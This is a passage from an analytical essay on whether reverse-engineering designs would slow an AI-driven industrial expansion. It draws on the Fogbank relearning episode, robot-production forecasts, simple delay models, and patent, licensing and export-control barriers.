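Fogbank is the classified warhead material that, as the Gillis noted, American engineers had to learn to make again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what happened. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and later dismantled the plant, keeping only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began refurbishing one type and needed more Fogbank.

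NNSA had few records and almost none of the old staff, so it expected trouble. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process, so that the first refurbished warhead would be ready in September 2007. Staff would practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. But the new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic building schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and the pilot work stopped for a while when NNSA spent the money elsewhere. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. Despite an emergency effort called "Code Blue", the first warhead was delayed until September 2008.

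NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). That was about two years after the plant opened, as the planners had allowed for. If the plant had opened on time and everything else had gone the same way, Fogbank would have been ready a few months before the original deadline. GAO also notes that the plant's delay was almost exactly as long as the programme's.

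The problems cost an extra $69 million, of which only $22 million went to fixing Fogbank production. NNSA spent $23 million on a substitute and $24 million keeping an assembly plant ready while it had no refurbished warheads to assemble. The Gillis' figures for this episode, ten years and more than $90 million, probably also include much besides rediscovery.

NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe, and said it had met the usual difficulties of starting up a complex process. Another post on the Center's website argued that the audit showed bad management, not missing expertise. Missing expertise and bad management both seem to have played a part. NNSA learned in the pilot plant that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, which it would hardly have needed to discover if the old knowledge had survived. But bad management used up the time set aside for learning.

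NNSA could have developed a substitute from the start. It dropped the idea in 2000, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again." NNSA also could not yet use computer models to show convincingly that a substitute would behave the same way. By 2007 the models were good enough for it to begin work on one, which it hoped to approve in 2009. Fogbank was ready first, but only because its plant had already been built. Better simulation, perhaps with AI, would make a substitute a stronger option today.

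NukeWatch's *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts* describes a later audit, which found that recipes for weapon materials other than Fogbank were also poorly documented or that staff rarely practised the processes.

### What the growth forecasts assume

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes industrial growth in stages. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill list three: AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines build more of themselves, and finally factories make things with atomic precision. Davidson and Hadshar expect the first stage to raise output roughly tenfold, mainly through better-run production. Firms could therefore achieve much of that increase with designs they already have.

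Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work but used the production methods of 2017. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of their equipment, to calculate the fastest rate at which the industries together could reproduce themselves by reinvesting their output. At that rate, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. But the first doubling would take several years, because America now makes many consumer goods and relatively little machinery. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

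Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, assume that ordinary human managers and workers remain in charge. If money were not a constraint, building a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant could take only 6 to 10 months. Of all the parts, reducers would limit production most. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number built in 2025. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

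Other estimates of the speed vary more widely. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, thinks that converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years, but that it might take much longer. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or more robots.

Davidson and Hadshar, Binder, and Denain and Rivière don't count reverse engineering among the main limits on a buildout. This is only weak evidence that copying would be quick, because they mostly assume the designs are already available. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), models a closed economy, which has to make every kind of machine it now imports. In such a model, an entry for chip-making machinery can't reflect the fact that a single Dutch company makes a vital kind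 of it. The third part of the series gives each industry its own construction and delivery delays, but sets the delay for intellectual property to zero.

The same part also lets industries go back to older methods, which used more labour and less equipment. For 97 of 398 industries, a program can choose the cheapest recipe from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Even if only the most comparable goods can switch, the doubling time falls from about nine and a half months to seven and a half. But the tables record what a steelworks bought in 1947, not how its workers ran it, and the history of Fogbank suggests that somebody would have to relearn the old methods first. Ordinary steelmaking is far better documented than Fogbank, a secret warhead material, so AI could probably recover much of the know-how from old handbooks.

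### Copying, building and buying parts

A copying lag can disappear behind the time needed to build a factory. Suppose the building can go up before engineers know how to make the product, but they can't fit out the production line until they do. If recovering the design and process takes *C* months, the building takes *B* and fitting out takes *E*, production starts after

max(*B*, *C*) + *E*

The table's totals, nine months for a Chinese factory and 24 months for a Western one, come from Denain and Rivière. The split between building and fitting out is invented.

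| Months to recover the design and process | Chinese factory (6 + 3) | Western factory (18 + 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the firm has the design) | 9 | 24 |
| 10 | 13 | 24 |
| 24 | 27 | 30 |
| 120 | 123 | 126 |

If recovering a design from an object takes ten months, it delays the start of production by four months in China. It adds no delay in the West, because building the factory there takes at least that long. A ten-year recovery, which would not be surprising for a modern jet engine, would determine the start date anywhere.

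Factory delays also come back with every round of expansion, whereas engineers have to recover a design only once. Binder's series illustrates this with an economy that has one kind of capital. If capital would grow at a rate *r* without delays, and new capital takes *τ* years to come into use, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gτ*)

The series' figure for factories working around the clock is *r* = 0.79 a year. With a half-year delay, *g* falls to about 0.59 (0.58 in the full model), and output doubles every 14 months instead of every ten and a half. Over ten doublings, the half-year delay adds about three years, which is more than a single two-year copying lag would add.

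Copying may also be unnecessary until existing supplies run out. If the supply of a part could cover *H* times the present need, and the need doubles every *d* years, the supply lasts for

*d* × log₂ *H*

years. A copy that is ready before then holds nothing up. For humanoids and reducers, *H* is about 31. At the recent pace of one doubling every six months, robot makers would reach the limit in about two and a half years, and at one every nine months in a little under four. An experienced gear-maker who started copying a reducer at once would quite likely finish sooner. Reducers need accuracy to within micrometres but no clean rooms, so they should be much easier to copy than chips, although a copier would still have to test how long they last.

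The real margin is smaller, because other industries use reducers too. Robots with dexterous hands could also need three times as many, which would cut the two and a half years to about 1.7. Gasgoo's *Musk's Next Card* warns that producing 10 million Tesla robots a year would strain suppliers to their limits. Even with the drawings for a reducer, someone would still have to build the machines and factories to make tens of millions of them.

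A state that already has too few AI chips has no such margin, so any delay in copying chip-making machines counts almost in full.

AI could make copying more important relative to other delays, even while it makes copying faster. Binder's series suggests that robot crews working day and night might build a factory in three to six months. If copying a machine took ten months, it would delay the start of production at a factory built in three months, but not at one that took two years to build.

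### If the owners won't share

Thousands of separate firms hold America's machine drawings, and each has reasons to keep them from its rivals. An AI-directed firm could therefore have to copy from objects even in its own country.

In a boom, a firm has good reason to expand, and it can do so without revealing its trade secrets. If it can't expand fast enough, a licence becomes very valuable. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks and does about $260,000 of work a year. Getting 10,000 such robots a year earlier would bring about $2.6 billion of extra work, before costs, and a buyer could offer the designer a good share of that. Some owners would still refuse, because a licensee can become a competitor. A refusal does the most damage when there is only one maker. Hitachi would not sell its train technology to China,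 but Kawasaki agreed to sell its own, and China needed only one Japanese supplier.

Firms could also improve considerably without their rivals' secrets. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top gets roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than an average one. *The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes about a third of the variation in productivity between plants to management, research, computing and workers' education, which AI could plausibly supply on its own.

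Patents create little need to copy from objects, because a patent publishes the invention. Others can't legally use it without permission, usually for up to 20 years from filing, and copying from an object infringes just as much as copying from a drawing. But permission to use a patent doesn't provide the know-how. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it did not offer to teach other manufacturers its process. The South African company Afrigen had to work from published information and had made only laboratory quantities of its own version by early 2022.

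Governments can override patents more easily than they can get firms to reveal secrets. US law lets the federal government use a patented invention without permission and pay compensation afterwards. A government could also order a firm to hand over its drawings, but it can't easily order engineers to teach well. Firms that expect to lose their designs may write less down. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in industrial growth, and the power to make firms cooperate is one reason they might. But democracies have used similar powers in wartime. Denain and Rivière cite the conversion of American car factories to military vehicles. They also note that America needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with massive government funding.

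Export controls are harder to get around, because neither an order nor a generous offer works on a company whose own government forbids the sale. The controls can cover drawings, training and AI as well as machines. Binder notes that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release. The states that most need to copy machines might therefore have to use weaker AI than their rivals.

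America could face refusals too. Many makers of robot parts are in the same Chinese manufacturing clusters as their customers, and China could stop exporting reducers. American firms would then have plenty of finished reducers to take apart and copy, but they could also buy from the established Japanese makers or pay them for a licence, and would probably try both first.
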